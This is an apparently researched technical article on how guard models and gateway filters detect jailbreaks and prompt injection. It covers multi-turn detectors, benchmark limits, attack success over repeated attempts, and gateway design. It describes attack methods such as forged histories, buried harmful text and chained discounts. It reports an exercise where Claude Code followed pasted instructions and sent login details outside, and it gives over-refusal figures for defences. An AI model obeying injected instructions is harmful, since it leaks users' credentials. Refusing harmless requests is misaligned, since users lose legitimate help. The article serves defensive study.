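The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model, both scored close to 1 on conversations generated by software. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, meaning it ranked about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Both models had the whole conversation, so the difference lies in how well they judged it. An operator who tested them only on generated conversations would have had little reason to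 prefer either.

The paper's own detector, CRA-Net, scored 0.919 on the human-written conversations after training only on generated ones. The paper leaves CoSafe, another collection of conversations, out of its main comparison because of the conversations' lengths. If attacks in a test are consistently longer or shorter than harmless conversations, a detector can score well just by measuring length.

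A guard model can process a conversation message by message instead of reading it as one long text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Zscaler that first turns each message into a compact set of numbers. A second, smaller part of the model then compares the messages and goes back to the details of any that need a closer look. This reduces the computation needed for long conversations, and the detector can still connect one turn with another.

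The detector reached an F1 score of 0.9394 on a test of 14,038 conversations. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic and the strongest competitor in the test, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-alarm rate. That is a good result for a specialised detector, but an F1 score doesn't show how many customers would be wrongly blocked. For example, a detector that catches 94% of attacks and wrongly flags 6% of harmless conversations has an F1 of 0.94 if half the test conversations are attacks. If only one in 1,000 of the furniture shop's conversations were an attack, the same detector would wrongly flag about 60 harmless conversations for every attack it caught.

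### How much do these defences reduce successful attacks?

Miah and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They used 120 harmful requests and seven automated attack methods that work over several messages or attempts. The attacks succeeded for 74.9% of the requests on average without a defence, and for 55.1% with Llama Guard 3 and the adapted instructions.

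The adapted guard model received the whole conversation after each answer from the main model. If it classified the answer as unsafe, the system replaced the answer with a general refusal. This reduced one attack's success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%, but another's only from 90.8% to 89.2%.

These figures are not detection rates, which Miah and colleagues don't report for the guard model. A guard model can catch many attempts and still leave a high success rate, because the attacks allowed several attempts at each request and one success was enough. For example, if every attempt would succeed without a guard model and the guard model stops half of them, an attacker with three independent attempts would still succeed with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

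The test also didn't include a version of Llama Guard that read only the latest exchange, so it doesn't show how much the model gained from reading the whole conversation. Even with the full conversation and suitable instructions, this guard model wasn't a strong defence.

The last column below gives the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the main model answered in full, averaged over two tests.

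| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The main model alone | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted | A guard model checks each answer with the conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF | A filter predicts whether the conversation is moving toward unsafe content | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | Training on attacks over several turns | 44.4% | 87.5% |
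| Self-Reminder, adapted | Added instructions tell the main model to review the conversation | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | Training on preferred answers to such attacks | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | Training to reason about safety before answering | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | Training to assess the conversation before answering | 14.5% | 93.3% |

A gateway could run the adapted Llama Guard or NBF without changing the main model, or add the Self-Reminder instructions to each request. The other four defenses require training the main model, which a company usually can't do if it only calls a provider's model. Of the gateway's three options, Self-Reminder stopped the most attacks, but it also led the main model to refuse or only partly answer almost four in ten harmless requests.

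TRACE is the name of the defence as well as the paper. Before each answer, the trained model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation. It then writes a harmless and a hostile interpretation of the user's requests, scores how plausible each one is from 1 to 10, and decides whether to answer normally, answer cautiously or decline. Considering both interpretations is meant to keep the model from refusing whenever a sensitive subject comes up.

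The training conversations included 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. This mixture may help explain why TRACE answered about as many harmless requests as the undefended model. STAIR, which had no training on attacks over several turns, refused many requests because of their subject, including one from a composer who wanted a melody for an erotic film.

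In the attack conversations, TRACE found signs of manipulation in only 4% of first turns but 85% of seventh turns. It answered normally in 97% of first turns and declined in 76% of seventh turns. This supports reading earlier messages, since the first turns showed few signs of manipulation. TRACE found almost none in harmless multi-turn conversations.

Two of the seven attack methods were absent from TRACE's training. They succeeded for 20.0% and 19.2% of requests, which is higher than the average of 14.5% but much lower than their rates of 80.8% and 48.3% against the undefended model. The same training reduced the average success rate against another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%. These results are promising, though neither model is close to the strongest current ones. TRACE also adds delay because it writes an assessment of about 250 tokens before answering an ordinary message.

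The figures for harmless requests come from single prompts, so they don't measure how often each defence would refuse the furniture shop's customer who asks about the lawsuit, gets a refusal and then asks for a delivery on Saturday. An operator would need to test long, harmless conversations separately.

### Can harmless text change the verdict?

Reading more text can also make a guard model less reliable. She et al. tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. They compared a guard model's verdict on a question alone with its verdict on the same question plus five harmless Wikipedia passages.

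The study tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers instructed to act as guard models. They set the models' randomness to zero and used 6,795 harmful questions. The correct verdict was "unsafe" with or without the passages.

On average, the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. Its verdict changed in 24% of cases, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. In 1,000 harmful questions, about 216 verdicts would go from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, so the guard model would miss about 192 more questions overall.

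One passage caused most of the changes in verdicts, and adding more had a fairly small effect. Unrelated passages also changed verdicts. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, and the problem is different from text exceeding a guard model's input limit.

She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that guard models often refuse. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, but only 33% of those changes were for the worse. The rest corrected false blocks. Harmless text seems to push guard models toward a "safe" verdict, which makes them more accurate on harmless questions but less accurate on harmful ones. An operator who tested only harmless traffic might conclude that the added text had improved the filter.

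The guard models were also inconsistent when judging answers. The researchers gave them 54,179 answers from eight language models, first with only the original question and then with the passages added. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts changed even though the answers were the same. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

Making GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers, but GPT-oss-20B often ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict. Instructions to ignore the retrieved passages also reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five guard models, a larger share of the remaining changes on harmful questions was for the worse.

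In this study, the passages were part of the user's message, so the instruction to judge "ONLY THE LAST" message didn't exclude them. A gateway that put retrieved text in a separate tool message might get better results, but the study didn't test this. Its results apply most directly to applications that paste documents into the user's message and to gateways that join everything into one text.

The position of the forbidden part can matter too. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) moved the harmful part of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guard models did much worse when the harmful part came early in a longer prompt. The same weakness could affect the Harlow Timber conversation, since the supplier's name comes near the beginning and many turns could follow it. However, the study tested single prompts rather than conversations.

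Their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, was less sensitive to position. Instead of writing a verdict as Llama Guard does, it hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Its score is:

s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

A positive score means the "unsafe" label explains the text better. The score depends on every part of the text, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.91 out of 100 on six safety tests, almost the same as the 84.83 of WildGuard, an older guard model. It correctly passed 87.9% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard.

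Lek and colleagues also tested whether the prompt influenced a guard model's verdict on the answer too much. The prompt changed the verdict in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other models, but in only 6% for LLaDA-Guard. A guard model needs the prompt to interpret some answers, but it shouldn't flag a polite refusal as harmful because the prompt was harmful. Models with separate instructions for judging prompts and answers largely avoided this error.

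### Judging an answer together with its conversation

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on this approach. Its classifiers protect Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer.

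The company first wrote rules, which it called a constitution, listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generated training examples from these rules. The rules covered harmless subjects related to the forbidden ones, such as high-school chemistry, so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish the two.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, in an exercise called red teaming. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. The test required answers to ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One report seemed to meet that standard, but only because an error in the software around the classifier let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

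That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the early version, so they don't show how the later one would have done against the same testers.

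The answer classifier in this design didn't read the user's question, so it could miss a forbidden answer that looked harmless by itself.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the input before the model answers, then the answer as the model writes it, reading both in the context of the preceding conversation. They compared this design and two versions that use less compute with their own implementation of the older design. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

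| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

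The exchange classifier allowed about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt as the older design and refused about half as many requests, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more.

The evidence that context caused the improvement is weaker. With so few jailbreaks, chance strongly affects the results. If the first two systems in the table had been equally strong and every attempt independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time. The three exchange systems combined had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. A total that low would occur less than 5% of the time if they were no better than the older design. But the tests also differed in their questions and in how the company paid participants.

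Model size is another possible cause. The exchange classifier used a larger model to read answers than the older design did, which is why it needed 50% more compute. A larger model might have done better even without the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues give good reasons to expect context to help, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of context from that of model size.

The third system in the table saves money by using a small classifier to screen every exchange and a larger one to check only those the small one flags. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one flags a share f, the average cost is:

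c₁ + f × c₂

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and flagged about 10% of traffic. Using the large classifier only on flagged traffic therefore cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as using it every time. Newer models and more efficient software provided the rest of the saving. A false alarm from the small classifier only leads to a second check, so the operator can set the small classifier's threshold low. However, the large classifier never reads an attack that the small one misses.

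Anthropic's final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. Most gateways can't use a probe because they call a provider's model and receive only its text. They could instead use two classifiers in sequence if they held back the answer while the classifiers ran.

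Anthropic tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The move to an exchange classifier therefore can't explain most of the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%.

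Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak but no universal one. The paid testing programme also found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These classifiers also had a narrow job and a lot of training data. The furniture shop could write similar rules for its lawsuit, allowing questions about where the oak comes from and forbidding questions about what Harlow Timber owes. It could then generate training conversations from those rules. Anthropic's results make this approach worth trying, but they don't show how accurate the shop's classifier would be.

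## How far can a filter in front of the model be trusted?

Suppose the furniture shop has closed all the gaps described so far, so its filter receives everything the main model does, labelled by author, and never times out. The filter will still pass some attacks and block some harmless requests, because it has to interpret what the text means. The shop needs to know how often the filter is wrong and how much work it takes an attacker to find an attack it misses.

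### What a benchmark score measures

Developers usually report a guard model's accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of examples already labelled as harmful or harmless. For example, *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares a small guard model of the same name with six larger ones. GLiGuard has 300 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the others have 7 to 27 billion. It scores all its labels at once instead of writing out a verdict. Checking a 64-token text takes it 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

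The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of the seven guard models on five benchmarks of prompts.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 74.1 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| GLiGuard | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.5 | 70.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
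| ShieldGemma | 80.5 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.6 |

Despite its small size, GLiGuard's average is within two points of the best, but the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. ShieldGemma, the largest of the seven, beats GLiGuard by 11.5 points on OpenAI Moderation and trails it by almost 42 on HarmBench.

The mix of examples in a benchmark also affects a filter's score. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain mostly clear-cut harmful prompts, so blocking too much lowers the score little on them. Zaratiana and colleagues combined GLiGuard's basic verdict with a second check that could only add blocks. The score rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation. The drop must come from harmless prompts that the second check blocked.

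The second check was kept because it raised the average from 87.0 to 87.7 on the same benchmarks used for the reported results, so the reported average is probably a little high. GLiGuard's training data also comes from the same project as WildGuardTest, so that benchmark may resemble the training data more than the shop's customers' messages would.

A serious limitation of benchmarks for guard models is that the attacks never change in response to the filter. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 attacks and a filter catches 490. An attack picked at random from the benchmark has a 2% chance of passing, but attackers don't pick at random. If the filter always gives the same text the same verdict, the ten attacks it missed will pass every time. An attacker who finds one can reuse it or post it online.

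A benchmark estimates how often requests in a fixed set pass the filter, meaning that s(V(M)) < t. An attacker needs only one forbidden request that passes the filter and that the main model then complies with. The developer could retrain the filter on the ten misses and get a perfect benchmark score without learning whether it misses other forbidden requests.

### How results change when the attacker adapts

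In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Its own tests illustrate this well, although they measure how well a model resists hidden instructions, not how well a separate filter detects them.

One test used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to attack models working on code. The standard version found no successful attack on Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan and Anthropic then trained a stronger version against earlier Claude models. With up to 200 attempts at each of 40 goals, it succeeded at least once on 57.5% of the goals when Opus 4.8 could reason before acting, and on 95% when it couldn't. Testing with only the standard version would have missed this weakness, though the rates may be lower on new goals because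 the stronger version had trained on the same 40.

Similarly, in web browsing, attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero on Anthropic's older automated test. The company then had professional testers develop new attacks in 129 more complex environments. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of those environments.

Filters have the same problem. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested resisted one automated attack well but did much worse against another that needed fewer resources. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a success rate of about 99% for its automated attacks on language models used as judges. It also says that retraining the judges on the inputs these attacks find can reduce the rate to near zero. That is a good reason to retrain, but an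 operator would also want to know whether a new search for attacks would succeed against the retrained judge.

### What happens over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 50% chance in 693. A program can send that many requests in an afternoon if the gateway doesn't limit how many it accepts.

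The formula can be compared with published results. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 "adaptive attempts". The test was Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which hides instructions in material that a model reads while using tools. The Opus 4.8 system card puts the Opus 4.7 rate after 100 attempts at 6.0% with reasoning and 4.8% without. All these figures measure the model's own resistance, so an operator can't use them as the pass rate of a filter in a gateway.

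The reported figures are lower than the formula's 9.5%, and there are two simple explanations. The first is rounding. A true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, but the formula gives 5.8% for 100 attempts at 0.06%.

The second is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The benchmark has 19. If all of them had a rate of 0.1%, the average after 100 attempts would be 9.5%. If two scenarios carried all the risk equally, at 0.95% each, it would be 6.5%, and if a single one carried it all, at 1.9%, it would be 4.5%. The average for one attempt is 0.1% in each case. More generally, if scenario i has success rate pᵢ and the average rate is p, then:

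average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Once a scenario has fallen, further successes there add nothing, and scenarios that never fall hold the average down.

Other results fit this explanation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how an earlier model did in a Gray Swan test, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for two newer models.

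| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% to 6.0% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
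| Opus 4.8, Shade on coding tasks, with reasoning | 7.0% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, and the gap is largest where the attacker has many attempts and a fairly high success rate per attempt. In the last row, all 200 attempts failed for 17 of the 40 goals, which would be almost impossible if every attempt at every goal had a 7% chance of success.

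An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. The Opus 4.7 figures probably don't capture much of this. Anthropic's article calls the 100 attempts adaptive, but according to the system card, Gray Swan selected the attacks from a pool that people had developed against earlier models, and the benchmark has become less informative for the newest models. When the stronger version of Shade attacked Opus 4.7 on coding tasks, it reached 60.0% of its goals within 200 attempts with reasoning on, and 92.5% with it off. The tasks are different, so the gap isn't all due to adaptation, but an operator shouldn't treat 5% to 6% as a ceiling.

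These results also show that the choice of main model matters. Schneier on Security reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons are hard to make from the developers' own documents. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published for models from the first half of 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates grow with repeated attempts.

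If a gateway's filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker has to change the text for each new attempt, but resending it unchanged can work if the verdicts are partly random. If such a filter blocks a forbidden request 99% of the time, an attacker who keeps resending the request has an even chance of getting it past the filter within 69 tries.

### When a forbidden request looks ordinary

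Some attacks get past a filter because nothing in the text distinguishes them from legitimate requests. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting instructions from an email into Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The instructions read like a routine task, but one step sent login details to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

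The employee was a real user who had typed the instructions, so a classifier looking for text that contradicts the user's wishes had nothing to find. Anthropic concludes that the only reliable defence here is outside the model, by blocking the connection to the outside server and keeping the login details out of reach.

The furniture shop has the same problem with refunds. "Please send the refund to my new account" might come from a customer who has changed banks or from a thief who has logged in as that customer. If the two conversations are identical, the filter will treat them the same way, even with access to the full text. Checking the account holder's name would help, but the name isn't in the conversation.

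### Is a complete filter possible?

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his argument in May 2026. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs.

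He starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length, so there are infinitely many possible prompts. Infinitely many of these are forbidden, because adding harmless text to the longest forbidden prompt would produce a longer one that is still forbidden. He then treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify.

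The proof concerns this statement about a forbidden prompt x and a number n:

"Every program that prints x is longer than n bits."

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.

Now suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of these prompts, whatever the size of n. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, starting with the shortest, until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt. The program prints that prompt and stops. Apart from a fixed part of c bits, it only has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For a large enough n:

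c + log₂ n < n

If c is 10,000 and n is a million, for example, the program is about 10,020 bits long. But it has printed a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. So for large n, there are true statements of this kind that the checker can't confirm.

The proof doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, while a filter only has to decide whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids any prompt containing any of the characters 0 to 9. There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a pattern list that looks for those ten characters enforces the policy perfectly. A filter that blocks everything also has no bypass. Proving that useful filters always have a bypass would require further assumptions,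 such as that the policy depends on meaning and that the filter must let most harmless requests through.

A filter also doesn't need proof before it blocks a request, because a guard model can classify a prompt correctly without proving anything about it.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. That limit makes the number of prompts finite, so a table listing the correct verdict for each one would in principle be a perfect filter. Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt, so nobody could build the table, though logic doesn't rule it out. The second proof also has a case in which short programs can print every forbidden prompt. In that case, the statement the checker fails to confirm is false, so the checker hasn't missed a truth.

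Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Filters often have to judge what a person means, and the same sentence can be a historical question, an academic one or a request for practical help. A finite set of rules can't anticipate every way to phrase a request. The tests above support this for rules about meaning, since attackers who could adapt kept finding requests or hidden instructions that worked.

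Knowing that every useful filter has a bypass would tell us little about how safe a particular filter is, because it means only that p is above zero in the repeated-attempts formula. An attacker with 1,000 attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding if p is one in a billion, but is almost certain to succeed if p is 1%. NIST says in its announcement that the proof gives no method for finding a bypass, and the proof doesn't show that finding one takes little effort.

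### When the filter has less computing power than the model

In practice, operators want a filter that is much faster and cheaper to run than the main model, so the filter may not be able to work out everything the main model can.

Suppose the furniture shop forbids discounts of more than 30%. A customer asks the assistant to take a tenth off the price of a table, then a fifth off the result, then another tenth off that. The total discount is 35.2%, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.648. The main model can do this calculation, but a small classifier may not be able to. If it can't, it can't reliably distinguish this request from a similar one that comes to 28%, so it will have to block both or pass both, like the filter that receives only "Yes, please go ahead".

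Unlike the errors in the earlier sections, this kind occurs even though the filter has all the text it needs. More training examples may help with common cases, but they won't help when working out a request's meaning takes more computation than the filter can do.

Benchmarks may not reveal this weakness. GLiGuard did better than models up to 90 times its size, which suggests that training matters more than size for the prompts in those tests. If most of those prompts are easy to understand, the result is weak evidence of how well GLiGuard handles requests that take several steps to work out.

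Using the main model as its own filter would close the gap in ability between the two, but it would require a second full model call. The filter and the model might also fail on the same requests, in which case the shop would pay for the extra call and get almost no extra protection.

A small filter can still be useful. Anthropic says the classifier that checks tool results for hidden instructions can be a small, fast model, separate from the one doing the reasoning. This makes sense for a stock database, where any sentence telling the assistant what to do is out of place. The shop would enforce the discount rule better by calculating the final price in ordinary code and refusing any order that breaks the limit.

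### Does a filter make attacks too expensive?

The usual reply is that a filter can be imperfect as long as getting past it takes attackers more effort than success is worth to them. NIST quotes Vassilev describing the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constantly searching for new bypasses, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

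With independent attempts, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average. If each attempt costs c, the average cost of a success is:

c / p

In the earlier furniture shop example, the model alone might comply with 5% of attacks, so an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. With the filter, 0.5% succeed and the attacker needs 200. At one cent per attempt, the filter raises the average cost of a successful attack from 20 cents to two dollars, which won't deter many people.

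The shop can raise the attacker's cost further by closing accounts that are blocked repeatedly. The filter blocks 90% of attacks, so about 180 of those 200 attempts leave a record. If the shop closes an account after ten blocks and a new account costs the attacker a dollar, the average cost rises by another $18, to $20. But the filter also blocks some honest customers' messages by mistake, so a low limit would lock some of those customers out.

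Whether $20 is enough to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Few people would spend that much for a screenshot of a rude chatbot. A fraudulent refund on an $800 table would easily repay it, so the shop shouldn't rely on the filter to protect refunds. Attackers can also share a bypass. If 1,000 people use it, the search costs two cents per person. How long the bypass keeps working can then matter more than how hard it was to find.

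The best evidence for the cost argument would come from giving the same attackers the same goals with and without the filter. Anthropic's system card comes close to this comparison. The table shows results for Opus 4.8, using reasoning, with and without the company's added safeguards. In the last column, the attacker had 200 attempts in coding and computer use, and ten in web browsing.

| Task | Success on a single attempt | At least one success in repeated attempts |
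|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 goals | 7.0% without, 2.1% with | 57.5% without, 37.5% with |
| Using a computer's screen, 14 test cases | 7.1% without, 5.1% with | 50.0% without, 57.1% with |
| Web browsing, 129 environments | 31.5% without, 0.5% with | 62.8% without, 3.9% with |

On coding tasks, the safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt by about 70%, but a persistent attacker still reached more than a third of the goals. In the computer-use test, the safeguards made no clear difference to an attacker with 200 attempts. The rise in the success rate from 50.0% to 57.1% comes from a single test case, in which one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

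The safeguards worked best for web browsing. With reasoning off, no attack succeeded against the protected model in any of the 129 environments. This is strong evidence, but a true success rate of up to about 2% of environments could still produce no successes. The testers also developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so attacks aimed at Opus 4.8 and its safeguards might succeed more often.

These figures can't be applied directly to an ordinary gateway, because many of the safeguards are probes, which most gateways can't use. They still show why an operator should measure both columns, since a filter that blocks most single attempts may do little against an attacker who has time to keep trying.

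The quality of the filter matters more than having one. In an earlier test of web browsing, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones.

The number of attempts is only a rough measure of an attack's cost, because an hour of an expert's time costs far more than a request. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the hours people spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers. Working out how much of that time was due to the classifiers would also require knowing how long similar people take to break the same model without them.

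The comparison should also include the filter's cost to the operator. With the safeguards on, Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to attack on coding tasks than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic accepted this because it considered the new balance between robustness and false alarms better. The furniture shop has to make a similar choice. A filter that costs the shop $50 a day in delays, model calls and lost orders isn't worth having if it only prevents one rude screenshot a month. It probably is worth having if it also keeps hundreds of phone numbers from reaching the provider, even though a determined attacker could get past it.

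## How can a gateway be built and tested to judge what the model receives?

A gateway should forward only text that its filter has inspected, exactly as the filter inspected it. This rule closes most of the gaps in what filters check. It doesn't make the filter more accurate, but it means that forbidden text can reach the main model only when the filter misclassifies it, so the operator knows where to look for the fault.

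### One message list for the filter and the model

A gateway can easily break the rule if it extracts some text for the filter and then forwards the original request. The provider parses that request again and may find text the gateway missed. This could have happened when Kong's filters failed to recognise one of OpenAI's labels.

Parsing the request only once is safer. The gateway turns it into a single message list, gives that list to the filter, and writes a new request to the provider from the same list. Any text the gateway doesn't recognise is therefore left out of what the model receives. The customer may then get a strange answer or an error, but somebody will probably report that, whereas a message the filter skipped would go unreported. The drawback is that a provider's new features won't work until the gateway's developers add support for them.

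Kong warns that some characters look like blank space on a screen but still reach the model, and it publishes patterns that block them. If a filter removes such characters before judging a message, the gateway should forward the cleaned message, not the original. Likewise, if the gateway masks a phone number, any later filter should read the masked version.

The filter doesn't have to check the system prompt and tool definitions on every request. The furniture shop's staff can approve them once, and the gateway can add its own copies after the filter has run. This also prevents false blocks on the word "lawsuit" in the system prompt, while the filter still checks any text that a client labels "system".

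| Part of the request | What the shop's gateway could do |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | Add its own approved copies and refuse any from the client |
| New customer message | Filter it and forward the filtered version |
| Earlier messages | Take them from its own record, or compare the client's copy with a record |
| Tool results | Filter them as untrusted text |
| Photos and files | Filter them, or refuse those the filter can't read |
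| Fields it doesn't recognise | Leave them out or refuse the request |

The rule requires the gateway to refuse a request if a check can't run. An operator who prefers to fail open should make an exception for particular filters rather than for the whole gateway.

### Who keeps the conversation history?

In the strictest design, the company stores the conversation history. The application sends only the customer's new message and a conversation number, and the gateway adds the earlier messages, so a client can't invent an earlier answer from the model. The gateway has to check that the conversation belongs to the caller, and the company has to store the messages securely.

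*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history without protection against changes, and forged histories made prompt injections three to eight times as successful.

If the application has to keep the history, the gateway can still detect a changed message by storing a hash of the original instead of the message itself. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same text always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a different text that also gives it.

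Giovanny and colleagues tested hash checks on edited conversation histories. In each model's tests, the checks caught all 126 edits and raised no false alarms. This is expected, since the comparison is exact and doesn't depend on the model. A matching hash shows only that a text hasn't changed, not that it is true. For example, a customer's false claim that the shop promised a refund would pass the check as long as nobody had edited it.

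Separate hashes for each message don't reveal whether a client has reordered or relabelled the messages. To catch that, the gateway can include the previous hash and the role in each new one:

h₁ = H(role₁, text₁)

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, roleₖ, textₖ)

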